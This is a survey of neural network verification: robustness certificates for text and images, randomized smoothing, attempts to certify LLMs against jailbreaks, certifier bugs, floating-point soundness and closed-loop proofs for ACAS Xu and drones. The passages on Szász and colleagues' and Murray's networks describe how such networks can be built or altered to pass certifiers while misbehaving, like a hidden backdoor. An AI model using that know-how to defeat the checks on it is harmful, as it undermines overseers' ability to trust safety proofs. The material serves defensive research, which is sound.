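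Their method bounds how much a single edit can change the margin between two classes. If the margin is g and one edit can change it by at most G, the prediction stays the same for at least g/G edits, rounded down. With a margin of 2.7 and G = 1, that is two edits. To find G, they bound how much each layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs and multiply the bounds. They also constrain the network during training to keep G at or below 1.

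On AG-News, a set of news items sorted by topic, the best classifier tested was right on 74.80% of unaltered texts. On 38.80% of texts, it was right and certified to keep its answer under any single character edit. For two edits, the figure was 13.93%. The classifier has a single convolutional layer, which reads the text through a short sliding window.

A text, unlike an image, has a finite number of possible small changes, sometimes few enough to test them all. A news item had at most 85,686 variants at one edit, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested every one. The classifier was right on every variant for 62.07% of the texts. Their certificate misses more than a third of these texts, but it takes about a hundredth of a second per text, compared with 29 seconds for exhaustive testing. At two edits, exhaustive testing took too long.

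On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, training for certifiability lowered accuracy. An ordinarily trained classifier was 87.2% accurate but had no certified texts, while the constrained one was 66.6% accurate and had a certified accuracy of 7.2%. Another version, trained with a heavy penalty on G, had a certified accuracy of 55.7% but was only 56.2% accurate, about what one gets by giving every review the same answer. Ranking these classifiers by certified accuracy would therefore put the nearly useless one first.

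A one-character specification makes more sense for long texts than for short ones. Changing one letter in a long news item hardly ever changes its topic, but changing "not" to "now" in a short review can change its meaning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that shorter texts were harder to certify, and they think this is because a one-character change is more likely to alter the meaning of a short text.

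Certificates for word substitution use a narrower perturbation set. Each word has a list of permitted replacements, typically synonyms. The method draws a box around the vectors of each word and its replacements, then passes the intervals through the network as in the two-unit example of the first section. If "film" may become "movie" or "picture", and "good" may become "great" or "fine", the certificate for "The film was good" covers all 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. With ten replaceable words and three alternatives for each, one proof would cover 4¹⁰ (about a million) sentences.

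The lists make the proof possible. If any word could replace any other, the box at each position would contain the whole vocabulary, and the region would include every sentence of that length. The region leaves out reviews with "not" added, because the method allows no insertions, and it also leaves out rewordings such as "I enjoyed watching it". The method guarantees only that the answer stays the same when somebody swaps words on the lists, so the guarantee's usefulness depends on how well the lists are chosen.

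Randomized smoothing also has a version for text. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes parts of the text at random many times and lets the classifier vote on what is left. Suppose it deletes each token with probability p, and an attacker has replaced r tokens. With probability pʳ, all the replaced tokens disappear, and what remains is the same as it would have been without the attack. The winning class, with vote share μ, can therefore lose at most 1 − pʳ and keeps at least

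μ − 1 + pʳ.

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the share is at least 54% after five edits but could fall to 48% after six, so the certified radius under a simple majority rule is five edits. The same bound holds for any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements. *CERT-ED* (2024) develops edit-distance certificates for text classification. As with images, both certificates apply only to the smoothed classifier and hold with a chosen probability.

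Researchers have verified one text property that doesn't require a constant answer. Casadio and colleagues describe work by Welbl and others on the requirement that a model should not become more confident as words are deleted from its input. Like monotonicity for a braking controller, this requirement follows from what the input means. Deleting words removes evidence, which shouldn't make the model more confident, whatever the right label is.

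### When the output is an answer

A conversational large language model produces free text, and a good answer can take many forms. It is not an error if a small change in the question leads to a differently worded but equally good answer. A model that gives the same dangerous answer to a question and all its paraphrases satisfies invariance, but people care about what the answer contains and what happens if somebody acts on it.

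For an image classifier, the postcondition is easy to write (the class stays the same), but the precondition is hard. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) observes that a language model's safety property does not depend on the input, since harmful answers should never occur. There is therefore no original input to draw a ball around. The precondition can be any text, and the postcondition becomes the hard part, because nobody can write down precisely what makes an answer harmful.

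Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher and one of Rando's co-authors, makes this argument in a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He asks for a function that equals 1 whenever a model's answer gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise, and says he doesn't know how to write one. Even with such a function, he adds, a search for the worst case would need a version that changes smoothly, to measure whether the search was getting closer, and the search would have to work on discrete text.

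Carlini thinks research on image robustness went badly even though it had none of these problems. He counts over nine thousand papers in ten years and shows that progress on CIFAR-10 had levelled off. He can test a new image defence within two days, but he thinks nobody knows how to do that for a language model. When an audience member suggests that text might be easier to defend because it offers fewer possible inputs, he agrees that it might, but worries that nobody could tell whether a defence had worked.

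None of this proves that the function can't exist. The usual substitute is another language model that judges whether an answer is harmful. A specification could use the judge's verdict, but a proof would then inherit the judge's mistakes. Rando and colleagues point out that these judges fall short of human judgement, and that a defence built on a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly and still be ineffective where the judge fails. Human judgement is also imperfect, since non-experts struggle to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work.

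Rando and colleagues also set out a more hopeful view. An image classifier has to label cats as "cat" and everything else as something else, while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. That would be simpler if the outputs were easy to list, but the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms. The argument works better for actions, because a program can check whether an AI agent has sent an email without permission. Rando and colleagues accept that success is often directly measurable in such cases. So Carlini's objection is strongest for the content of answers and weaker for what an agent does with its tools.

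Casadio and colleagues suggest verifying a filter in front of the language model instead of the model. If the filter recognizes a question about identity, the system gives a fixed reply. When they only instructed Vicuna to give that reply, it did so unreliably and claimed to be human at least five times. The filter's postcondition is easy to write because it has two possible outputs, but the filter still has the coverage problem from the table above.

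### Certificates for language models

Existing verifiers cannot analyse the internal computations of a current large language model. Researchers have verified robustness to synonym substitutions in some transformers, the type of network behind these models, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe scaling to production models as an open challenge. Their own method doesn't cover transformers, partly because a tokenizer groups characters before they reach the network, and nobody has bounded how much a one-character edit can change the grouping.

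Work from 2025 and 2026 therefore relies heavily on sampling and voting. Smoothing uses only a model's outputs, so the mathematics is the same for a model of any size. Larger models still take more computation to certify, because a certificate based on 1,000 samples requires running the model 1,000 times.

Smoothing for images relies on Gaussian noise, which has no clear meaning for discrete tokens. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proposes removing random parts of the text instead. It adds that ordinary smoothing would also disturb the developer's instructions and formatting, which must stay constant for the application to work. *CluCERT* (2025) is another smoothing method. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) aims to certify robustness over whole conversations rather than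 single prompts.

Long answers rarely match word for word, so voting on whole answers means first sorting them into a few classes, such as harmful and harmless. This sorting requires the function Carlini could not write. The certificate can prove that the winning class is stable under the permitted edits, but not that the answers were sorted correctly.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies robustness to ordinary variation in a prompt rather than to an attacker's changes. Its certificates guarantee that a model fails on at most a stated fraction of the altered versions of an example, 0.1 in the paper's tests. They rely on general inequalities about averages. Chebyshev's inequality, for instance, implies that at most 10% of cases can lie more than about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean. If a model's average margin over random variants is more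 than about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, the model is wrong on at most 10% of them.

The paper could certify unmodified models only for certain tasks and to a limited extent, but a correction it calls debiasing raised the certified share considerably. Altered versions of certified prompts then scored close to 100%. This guarantee is weaker than robustness throughout a ball, because an attacker would look for the exceptions. It may be more useful for a system whose users merely phrase things differently, provided that the random variants resemble what those users type.

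*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies robustness to changes in the training data rather than the prompt. It builds on a method for classifiers that splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote. Changing one training item affects only one model, so it can at most move one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. The result withstands k changes if the leader is ahead by at least 2k + 1 votes, so a lead of 20 votes withstands nine changes.

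That method would treat any changed word in generated text as a failure, even a harmless one, and each changed word also affects all the words after it. The paper therefore certifies that a *particular* harmful output will not appear, whether a single token, a phrase or something that emerges over several turns. One of its examples is the difference between "2.2g" and "2.3g". Somebody has to specify the harmful output in advance, which is feasible for a wrong quantity but much harder for everything a model should not say.

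## What a certificate is worth in a deployed system

Most defenders of norm-ball certificates accept that real attackers can leave the ball. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the threat model "highly limited", but they think a network that fails inside the ball will "almost certainly" fail against realistic attackers too. That would make norm-ball robustness a useful first test. A network that fails it needs more work before anyone relies on it, though passing doesn't guarantee security.

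Exact rules also make research claims testable. If a paper claims that its defence withstands l2 changes of up to 1.5, anyone can refute it by finding a smaller change that defeats the defence. Carlini and colleagues point out that a defence with no stated threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They add that searching for the worst case can reveal failures that random testing would miss. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

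*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for proofs over defences that have merely survived known attacks. New attacks keep breaking defences that withstood the old ones, as happened to adversarial logit pairing. A sound certificate guarantees that no attack, old or new, can succeed inside the ball. Mangal and colleagues regard norm-ball robustness as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses and as the "bedrock" for robustness to other kinds of change. They start with norms partly because nobody can formalize when two inputs are similar in meaning.

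They also connect robustness with using the right features. In their illustration, one network recognizes a dog from the dog itself, while another relies on the tennis ball beside it and so misclassifies a picture of a cat. But robustness rules out only some of these shortcuts, since a robust network can still classify an MNIST digit by its number of bright pixels.

Mangal and colleagues admit that practitioners deploy networks without norm-ball robustness and have not widely adopted certified defences. They also concede that the threat model, besides being too weak, is too strong in assuming that the attacker fully controls the input.

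### Neither necessary nor sufficient

The two-unit network from the first section illustrates both faults. Suppose its inputs are readings from two sensors, the true readings are (0.6, 0.4), and A is the right answer. An attacker falsifies one reading without changing what the sensors measure, so A is still right.

Robustness in the ball is not enough to stop an attacker who controls only the first sensor. The network is provably robust at l-infinity radius 0.15, but the attacker can change the sensor's reading by 0.5, from 0.6 to 0.1. Both hidden units then output zero, the margin falls to −0.5, and the answer becomes B.

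If the attacker controls only the second sensor, the network can resist the attack without being robust throughout the ball. At radius 0.2 the network fails the robustness test because the input (0.4, 0.2) gives the answer B, but reaching that input requires changing the first reading, which this attacker can't do. With the first reading fixed at 0.6, the margin is at least 0.3 for any second reading of zero or more, so the attacker can't change the answer.

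If every input in a ball should get the same answer, robustness in that ball is generally sufficient against an attacker who can't submit anything outside it, and necessary against one who can submit everything inside it. The argument by Carlini and colleagues requires only that the attacker can submit everything inside the ball. Someone who uploads image files can do this because they can set every pixel, but someone who puts stickers on a road sign can't, because they can't control what the camera records to within a few brightness steps. A network that fails inside the ball might withstand the stickers, although it would be unwise to count on this. The failure may also be harmless if the rest of the system can tolerate a single wrong answer.

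The argument also applies only to attackers. The evidence that the norm ball is a good first test is much weaker for ordinary variation, because Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation between resistance to norm-bounded attacks and effective robustness on newly collected photographs.

### The distance to the nearest change of class

Cullen and colleagues argue that a certified radius is a safe distance from the nearest change of class, although papers usually present it as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example. The two are the same only if the network's current answer is right. Researchers can check this against the labels of their test images, but an operator has no label for a new image. An attacker may have altered the image before it reached the network. If the altered image lies deep enough inside the wrong class, the certifier will certify the wrong answer, and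 the nearest change of class may be a change back to the right one.

Their extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input. It has a favourite class, which it returns with probability 0.75 whatever the image shows. Suppose there are two classes and the smoothing noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The smoothing formula then gives

R = (0.5/2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.75) − Φ⁻¹(0.25)) = 0.25 × (0.674 + 0.674) ≈ 0.34

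at every input. This is the ideal radius, which assumes that the probabilities are known exactly, and estimating them from samples would make it a little smaller. Every image gets a certificate, including pure static. If half the test images belong to each class, half of the certificates are for wrong answers. Certified accuracy would reveal the problem by coming out at 50%, but calculating it requires labels.

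Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, who can use them to see which nearby changes are not worth trying. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A small certified radius might suggest that somebody has tampered with an image, since adversarial examples tend to lie close to a class boundary, but Cullen and colleagues say this is a heuristic with no theory behind it.

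They conclude that today's guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security". They worry that someone who believes a model is certifiably robust may see no need for other protection, even against attacks the certificate doesn't cover, such as rotations.

Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent about everything the certificate leaves out. One objection is that certificates are still research tools for specialists, and that researchers can deal with ease of use and wider adoption later. They answer that specialists also need clear statements of the limits, and that less technical people will read the claims as the tools spread.

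Cullen and colleagues' mathematical point is correct, but their prediction about users is harder to assess. They support it partly by analogy with differential privacy, which lets companies advertise a mathematical guarantee about personal data. If certified defences are as rare in practice as Mangal and colleagues suggest, few users can have been misled so far. The warning is better read as advice on how to describe certificates than as a report of harm.

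### Certifiers with bugs

A certificate can also be false if the program that issues it has bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray found three flaws in an earlier certifier by Klas Leino and others (*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, 2025).

That certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the margin between two classes can change per unit of l2 distance. If the margin at an input is greater than L × ε, no change of length ε can alter the answer. In the two-unit network, the first layer stretches the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most √2, ReLU never stretches it, and the output layer multiplies it by at most √5. So L is √10, or about 3.16. At (0.6, 0.4), where the margin is 0.7, the certified radius is 0.7/3.16, which is the full 0.22 found earlier. The program computes L only once, and each certificate then takes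 milliseconds.

If the computed Lipschitz constant L is too small, certificates can be false. Tobler and colleagues rescaled the weights of an ordinary MNIST network in a way that left its answers essentially unchanged but made the certifier greatly underestimate L. The certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at l2 radius 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

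The second flaw made the certifier approve any input whose class scores were all equal, at any radius, even though the slightest change to such an input can alter the answer. The third was a rounding error that turned L into zero for networks with very small weights, which again made every input look robust.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool for proving that code meets its specification. On normally trained networks, the old and new certifiers give nearly the same results. At l2 radius 0.3, the new one certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images and the old one 95.76%. The bugs therefore matter mainly when somebody exploits them, for example by publishing a network online with a false claim of robustness. The new certifier takes longer to set up and needed 19 hours to compute the constants for a CIFAR-10 network.

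### The network that actually runs

Tobler and colleagues proved their code correct for a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but no deployed network does. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. Networks normally use more digits than this, but they add many more terms. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images handled at once, and may change from run to run.

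*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier never certifies a false property of the exact mathematical network, while practical soundness requires the same for the network as it runs. None of the eight well-known verifiers tested in the paper was practically sound.

To test the verifiers, Szász and colleagues built MNIST networks that behave normally in some computing environments and misclassify almost everything in others. One network was 98.11% accurate at one numerical precision and 0.11% accurate at another. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least some of these networks. A proof in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still be about a different network from the one that runs. They expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions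 about the deployment environment, such as a known precision and a fixed order of operations.

Those networks were designed to deceive, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also looked at ordinary ones, using the verified certifier and the three networks on which Tobler and colleagues had tested it. At the usual 32-bit precision, the false certificates Murray found had l2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary images found no false certificates, though some could still exist. At 16-bit precision, which saves memory, the false certificates had radii of up to about 0.009.

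The result changes if an attacker can set the weights. Murray altered the MNIST network so that its rounding errors became about a million times larger, while its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier ignores rounding in the network, so it still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. Murray found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates, and to 370 (7.9%) of the certificates for a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network.

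Murray calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the ball, and requires the margin to exceed L × ε by that much. Increasing the Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem, because rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. A network's owner can tighten the estimate before deployment by also running the network at higher precision and measuring the difference.

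| Network and l2 radius | Certified accuracy, exact arithmetic | Allowing for 32-bit rounding | With measurements before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The downside was small on every network Murray tested except the CIFAR-10 network, one of six. At 16-bit precision the method could not certify any images. A proof assistant checked the theory, but nobody has formally verified the program that applies it. The theory also assumes standard rounding rules, which some specialized hardware does not follow.

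On this evidence, rounding is a minor concern for someone who trained the network and runs it at 32-bit precision or higher, but a serious one for someone who downloaded the network from a stranger.

### Variation between training runs

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, stopping each when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes per image to verify each network on the same 100 test images.

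At l-infinity radius 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across seeds. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.057 points. So networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in certified robustness.

Part of the spread comes from the choice of radius. The average certified share fell from 81.6% at radius 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 percentage points for every 0.001. A network whose certified radii were larger by 0.001, a quarter of one brightness step, would therefore score about 30 points higher. At radii where nearly all or nearly none of the images pass, the certified shares for different seeds would have to be much closer together.

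On a second dataset, photographs of Mars that a network must sort by whether they show frost, the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points. Le and Cao compare these figures with eleven papers on certified robustness whose largest improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. None of the eleven reported confidence intervals, and Le and Cao argue that the results are therefore unconvincing. Their experiment can't establish that, because they trained their networks in the ordinary way, while many of those papers train specifically for certifiability, which may reduce the variation. Nobody can tell from a single seed whether it does, but repeating the training a few times would show it.

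Because of this variation, a deployed system's certified accuracy applies only to its current weights. If the operator retrains the network on new data, even with the same method, the old figure is no longer valid. The operator could train several networks and keep the one with the most certificates, but its advantage may not carry over to other images. When Le and Cao split their 100 images in half, the correlation between the networks' scores on the two halves was at least 0.966 for MNIST but as low as 0.311 for the Mars photographs. With only 50 images in each half, chance probably accounts for some of the difference.

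### What a user may infer

Mangal and colleagues note that "certified" can refer to a way of training, a score on a test set, or a check that runs on each new input, where the system returns no answer if the check fails. Only the check on each new input gives an operator any information about the particular image just received.

Suppose such a check returns a certificate of radius r for the image the network received, and the certifier is sound for the hardware in use. The network then gives the same answer throughout the ball of radius r around that image. If noise or an attacker moved the image by at most r on its way to the network, the original also lies within the ball, so the disturbance did not change the answer. But the operator has to know from some other source that the disturbance was no larger than r.

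An operator can't conclude from a certificate that the answer is right, although on ordinary images a certificate can be evidence that it is. The CIFAR-10 network that Tobler and colleagues used classified 57.7% of the test images correctly. The certifier certified 46.12% of the images, and 35.95% were both certified and correctly classified. The network therefore classified about 78% of the certified images correctly, but only 40% of the others. An operator can't assume the same percentages for images from a different source. Nor can the operator rely on them when an attacker chooses the image, because the attacker can submit one similar to the roughly one-tenth of test images that had certificates for wrong answers.

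A missing certificate is ambiguous as well. Cullen and colleagues argue that a missing certificate is the only reliable information a certification method currently gives to act on. But a system that answered only when it had a certificate would reject 54% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Murray attacked the same network and found counterexamples for at least 33.4% of the test images. The remaining 20.5% had neither a certificate nor a known counterexample, so the network may be robust on those images and the bound too loose to prove it.

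## Specifications written from engineering knowledge

Norm-ball specifications require no knowledge of the task, but people who know the task can specify which situations matter and what a network should do in them. Engineers wrote specifications of this second kind for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and one of the most popular benchmarks in neural network verification.

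### ACAS Xu and its ten properties

ACAS Xu tells an aircraft, the ownship, how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes close. Its designers originally stored the advice in a precomputed table of over 2 gigabytes. That much memory is a problem for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to verify an early prototype of these networks.

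Each network receives five numbers: the intruder's distance, its direction, its heading relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks the system uses. The network returns a score for each of five advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

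One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. Katz and colleagues define this situation by intervals:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- the intruder's direction is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, which is within 2.4 degrees of the opposite direction;
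- the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

This region is a box, like an l-infinity ball, but it is not centred on an example, and its bounds define a dangerous encounter between aircraft. The property also includes the judgement that doing nothing, the "clear of conflict" advisory, is wrong there. It allows the other four advisories, so the network may switch from a left turn to a right turn within the box. Norm-ball robustness would forbid that switch, but would be satisfied if the network gave "clear of conflict" everywhere in the ball.

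Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties. Six held on every network they tested. Another held on 41 of 45 networks, and the verifier timed out on the other four. The verifier also timed out on the only network tested for an eighth property. The remaining two properties failed. In one of these failures, the verifier found an input for which the network's advice differed from the original table, and the team planned to retrain the network.

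The other failure exposed a mistake in the specification. The property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the team later accepted this behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Experts can therefore write a wrong specification too, but they can recognize the mistake when they see a counterexample.

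Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five arbitrary points. The network was robust at l-infinity radius 0.1 around three of them, but not even at 0.05 around the other two. They note that acceptable radii would have to be set for each point individually. An aircraft engineer could not determine from these results whether a radius of 0.05 is enough.

### From single advisories to collisions

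A network can satisfy the head-on property without preventing any near-collisions. The property covers aircraft that approach each other at over 1,900 feet per second from at most 1,800 feet away, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, no advice can keep them 500 feet apart, so a near-collision is unavoidable.

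Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advice avoids collisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, investigated this for the same networks using a closed-loop property: aircraft that start more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is inactive, must never come within 500 feet horizontally while at the same altitude. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows new advice exactly and immediately every second.

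Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. Round the positions, speeds and headings before they reach the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and a program can simply run it on each one.
2. Divide all possible near-collisions into cases. With the coarsest rounding there were 1,267,200.
3. For each case, calculate which situations could have led to it one second earlier, and keep those in which the network gives the necessary advice.
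4. Repeat until no earlier situation remains, which proves the case safe, or until the aircraft are out of range, which means that a path to a collision exists.
5. Replay that path on the original system without rounding. If no collision occurs there, use finer rounding and try again.

The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred in the original system. In one case, the network commands a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get away. In another, the ownship is already leaving the path of an intruder behind it, and the system steers the ownship back.

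A third collision takes 159 seconds to develop. A few seconds before it, the advice flips from weak left to strong right as the intruder's direction passes directly behind the ownship. At that point the angle jumps from −π to π, though the aircraft have hardly moved relative to each other. Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause. A small norm ball around an input on one side of the jump does not contain the nearly identical situation on the other side, so a local robustness test would not compare them.

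The single-step properties missed these collisions partly because they cover few situations. Both properties about an intruder straight ahead assume that the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more, but many of the collisions involved a slow ownship. Adding more properties of the same kind would not fully solve this, because each advisory in a sequence can be sensible while the sequence still ends in a collision. The slow ownship, for example, received an order to turn and still collided.

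Random simulation misses many of these collisions too. An earlier evaluation of the networks used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size under their own assumptions. A batch produced 17 collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when their vertical separation shrank during the encounter, so most of those batches produced none. Bak and Tran also warn against judging the system only by how much it reduces the total number of near-collisions, since it can do so and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

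### How far closed-loop verification reaches

Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards. They start from a set of possible states, calculate a set that contains every state the system can reach a moment later, and repeat. If none of the calculated sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period they cover. As with interval bounds, each step can add states that the system cannot actually reach, and this looseness accumulates over time.

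ARCH-COMP is an annual competition with a category for such systems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks. In one, a car follows another that suddenly brakes, and for the next five seconds the gap must stay above

10 + 1.4 × the following car's speed,

which is 52 metres at 30 metres per second. All four tools proved this, the slowest in 3.2 seconds. The proof covers initial gaps from 79 to 100 metres, but each car's initial speed may vary by only 0.2 metres per second.

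Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. Pilots can follow an advisory with different accelerations, and the result depends on which ones the tools assume. When the pilot's aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, it stays clear of the intruder if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but not if the pilot always picks the worst one. When it starts out descending faster, the tools found violations even with the middle acceleration.

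In one of the competition's benchmarks, where a robot must get around an obstacle, robustness training also made a controller easier to verify. One controller had ordinary training on single points, and another learned from whole sets of nearby states. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Another tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the second.

The systems are still small. No controller has more than a thousand neurons or twelve inputs, and none works from camera images. The longest period is 40 seconds, for a docking spacecraft whose speed limit depends on its distance from the target. No tool has solved that benchmark, although JuliaReach proved safety for half the range of starting speeds. The results are almost the same as in 2025, except that JuliaReach is faster.

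### From metres to network inputs

One of the ACAS Xu properties applies to intruders at least 55,947.691 feet away. Pilots don't need distances to the thousandth of a foot, so somebody probably chose a round number on the network's own scale and converted it to feet. Networks learn best when their inputs have similar ranges, so engineers usually rescale physical quantities first. The verifier then has to work with the rescaled numbers, which are meaningless to an expert in the task.

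Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, use "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about physical quantities with proofs about a network's numerical inputs and outputs. (Casadio and colleagues used the same term for the mismatch between sentences and vectors.) They demonstrate their tool for bridging the gap, also called Vehicle, on a simulated car that must stay on a straight road 6 metres wide despite a changing crosswind. The wind speed shifts by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. A small network receives the current and previous sensor readings and adjusts the car's sideways velocity.

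The proof that the car stays on the road has three steps:

1. In Agda, a program for writing and checking proofs, Daggitt and colleagues proved that the car stays on the road with *any* controller that meets one condition. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the controller's output plus twice the current reading minus the previous reading must lie between −1.25 and 1.25.
2. Vehicle translates the condition into the network's units. Positions from −4 to 4 metres become numbers from 0 to 1 by the formula (position + 4)/8, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. With x₀ and x₁ as the rescaled current and previous readings and y as the output, the condition on the output becomes 2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y < 5.25.
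3. Marabou, the verifier, proves that the trained network meets the translated condition.

The 3.25 metres are presumably the 3 metres from the centre to the edge of the road plus the largest sensor error. A different road or sensor would therefore need a different specification, even for the same network.

Vehicle lets people write the condition once, in metres, instead of writing it separately for training, for the verifier and for the proof about the rest of the system, and having to trust that the versions agree. It also converts counterexamples back into metres. If someone retrains the network, the Agda proof fails until Marabou has checked the new version.

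Vehicle cannot prove anything that Marabou cannot, so the conditions must be linear. It also assumes exact arithmetic, a problem discussed in the previous section. Daggitt and colleagues call the car a toy example and say the method is hard to apply to vision and language, where nobody has a clear definition of correct behaviour.

### A gliding drone

In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) verified physical properties and an epsilon-ball property on the same controllers. The drone, which exists only in simulation, is a few centimetres wide and is modelled on the gliding seed of the Javan cucumber. It steers by shifting its centre of mass. A tiny network with 11 hidden units takes six numbers describing the drone's motion and position as input, and is meant to keep the drone on a straight downward path.

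Ideally, they would have proved that after some time the drone always stays within a distance y* of the path. They split the task because Marabou cannot handle the equations of flight and CORA cannot handle unlimited time. Using Vehicle and Marabou, they checked five properties of the network alone, for one controller with ordinary training and another with adversarial training.

| Situation | What the network must do | Result |
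|---|---|---|
| Above the path by y* or more | pitch the drone down | holds only from y* = 46 (ordinary) or 30 (adversarial) |
| Below the path by y* or more | pitch it up | holds only from y* = 42 (both) |
| Within y* of the path, at a moderate pitch angle | keep its output in a narrow middle range | fails for every y* |
| Just above the path, moving fast and pitching down quickly | pitch it up | holds for every y* |
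| Within ε of a training input | keep its output close to the output for that input | depends on ε and on the permitted change |

The first four properties cover all inputs in the range of the training data and specify which way the drone should turn. A controller that never moved the centre of mass would be perfectly robust but would fail at least one of the first two properties. The results for those two are poor. The drone's horizontal position varies by only about 41 units in the training data, so a guarantee that starts 30 or 42 units from the path is almost worthless, as Kessler and colleagues acknowledge.

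The epsilon-ball results look much better, with pass rates of 100% in many settings, mostly because of how the researchers defined the test. The permitted change in output is a constant divided by ε, so it gets larger as the ball shrinks. Every setting that permits a change of 1 or more has a pass rate of 100%. With a permitted change of 0.01 and an ε of 0.001, the pass rate is 17.0% for the ordinary network and 23.9% for the adversarially trained one. An engineer could not tell from any of these percentages whether the drone would follow its path.

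The closed-loop analysis comes closer to answering that. CORA proved that the drone with the adversarially trained controller is within 2 units of the path after 20 seconds, but could not prove this for the ordinary controller. Adversarial training may be the reason, though Kessler and colleagues point out that the networks may also differ in how well they learned the basic task. The proof allows only the starting height to vary. The researchers had to simplify the equations and divide the starting heights into smaller ranges, and some calculations still took over eight hours.

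### Laws of physics as specifications

Some networks predict how a physical system will behave instead of controlling it. Their predictions should obey the laws of physics, which gives engineers a specification that needs no labelled examples. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, use a pendulum slowed by friction. For a pendulum of mass m and length l, at height h and with angular velocity ω, the energy is

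E = mgh + ½ml²ω²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The network receives the current state and predicts the next one. Since friction only removes energy, the specification is that E(next state) ≤ E(current state) for every current state.

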